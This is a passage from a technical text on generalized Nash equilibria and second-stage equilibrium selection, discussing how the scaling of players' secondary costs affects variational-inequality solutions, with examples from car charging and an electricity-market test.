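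The question of fair prices can also return. In the common-cost game, V is the line segment x1 + x2 = 1. Suppose player 1 wants the whole unit and player 2 wants half, so they choose the second costs ½(x1 − 1)² and ½(x2 − 1/2)². Neither player can move alone without leaving V, so every point of V is a GNE of the second game. The VI's solution is (3/4, 1/4), but only because the VI requires equal multipliers. If player 2 doubles its second cost, the solution becomes (2/3, 1/3). Players who design their own second costs therefore have a reason to scale them up, and nobody has the authority to set a common scale.

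This difficulty disappears when V consists of separate sets, one for each player, as in the cycle experiment with boxes. The second game is then an ordinary Nash game, and its equilibria do not depend on the scale of any player's cost. If a car is indifferent between charging at one o'clock and at two, its second cost could represent a mild preference without any comparison with other cars, as long as its choice does not restrict theirs.

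Removing the planner also removes the only participant with a direct interest in the system as a whole. In the electricity-market test by Benenati and colleagues, the operator wanted less power to flow through the lines so that they would last longer. Line wear has no weight in the second game unless the players include it in their second costs.
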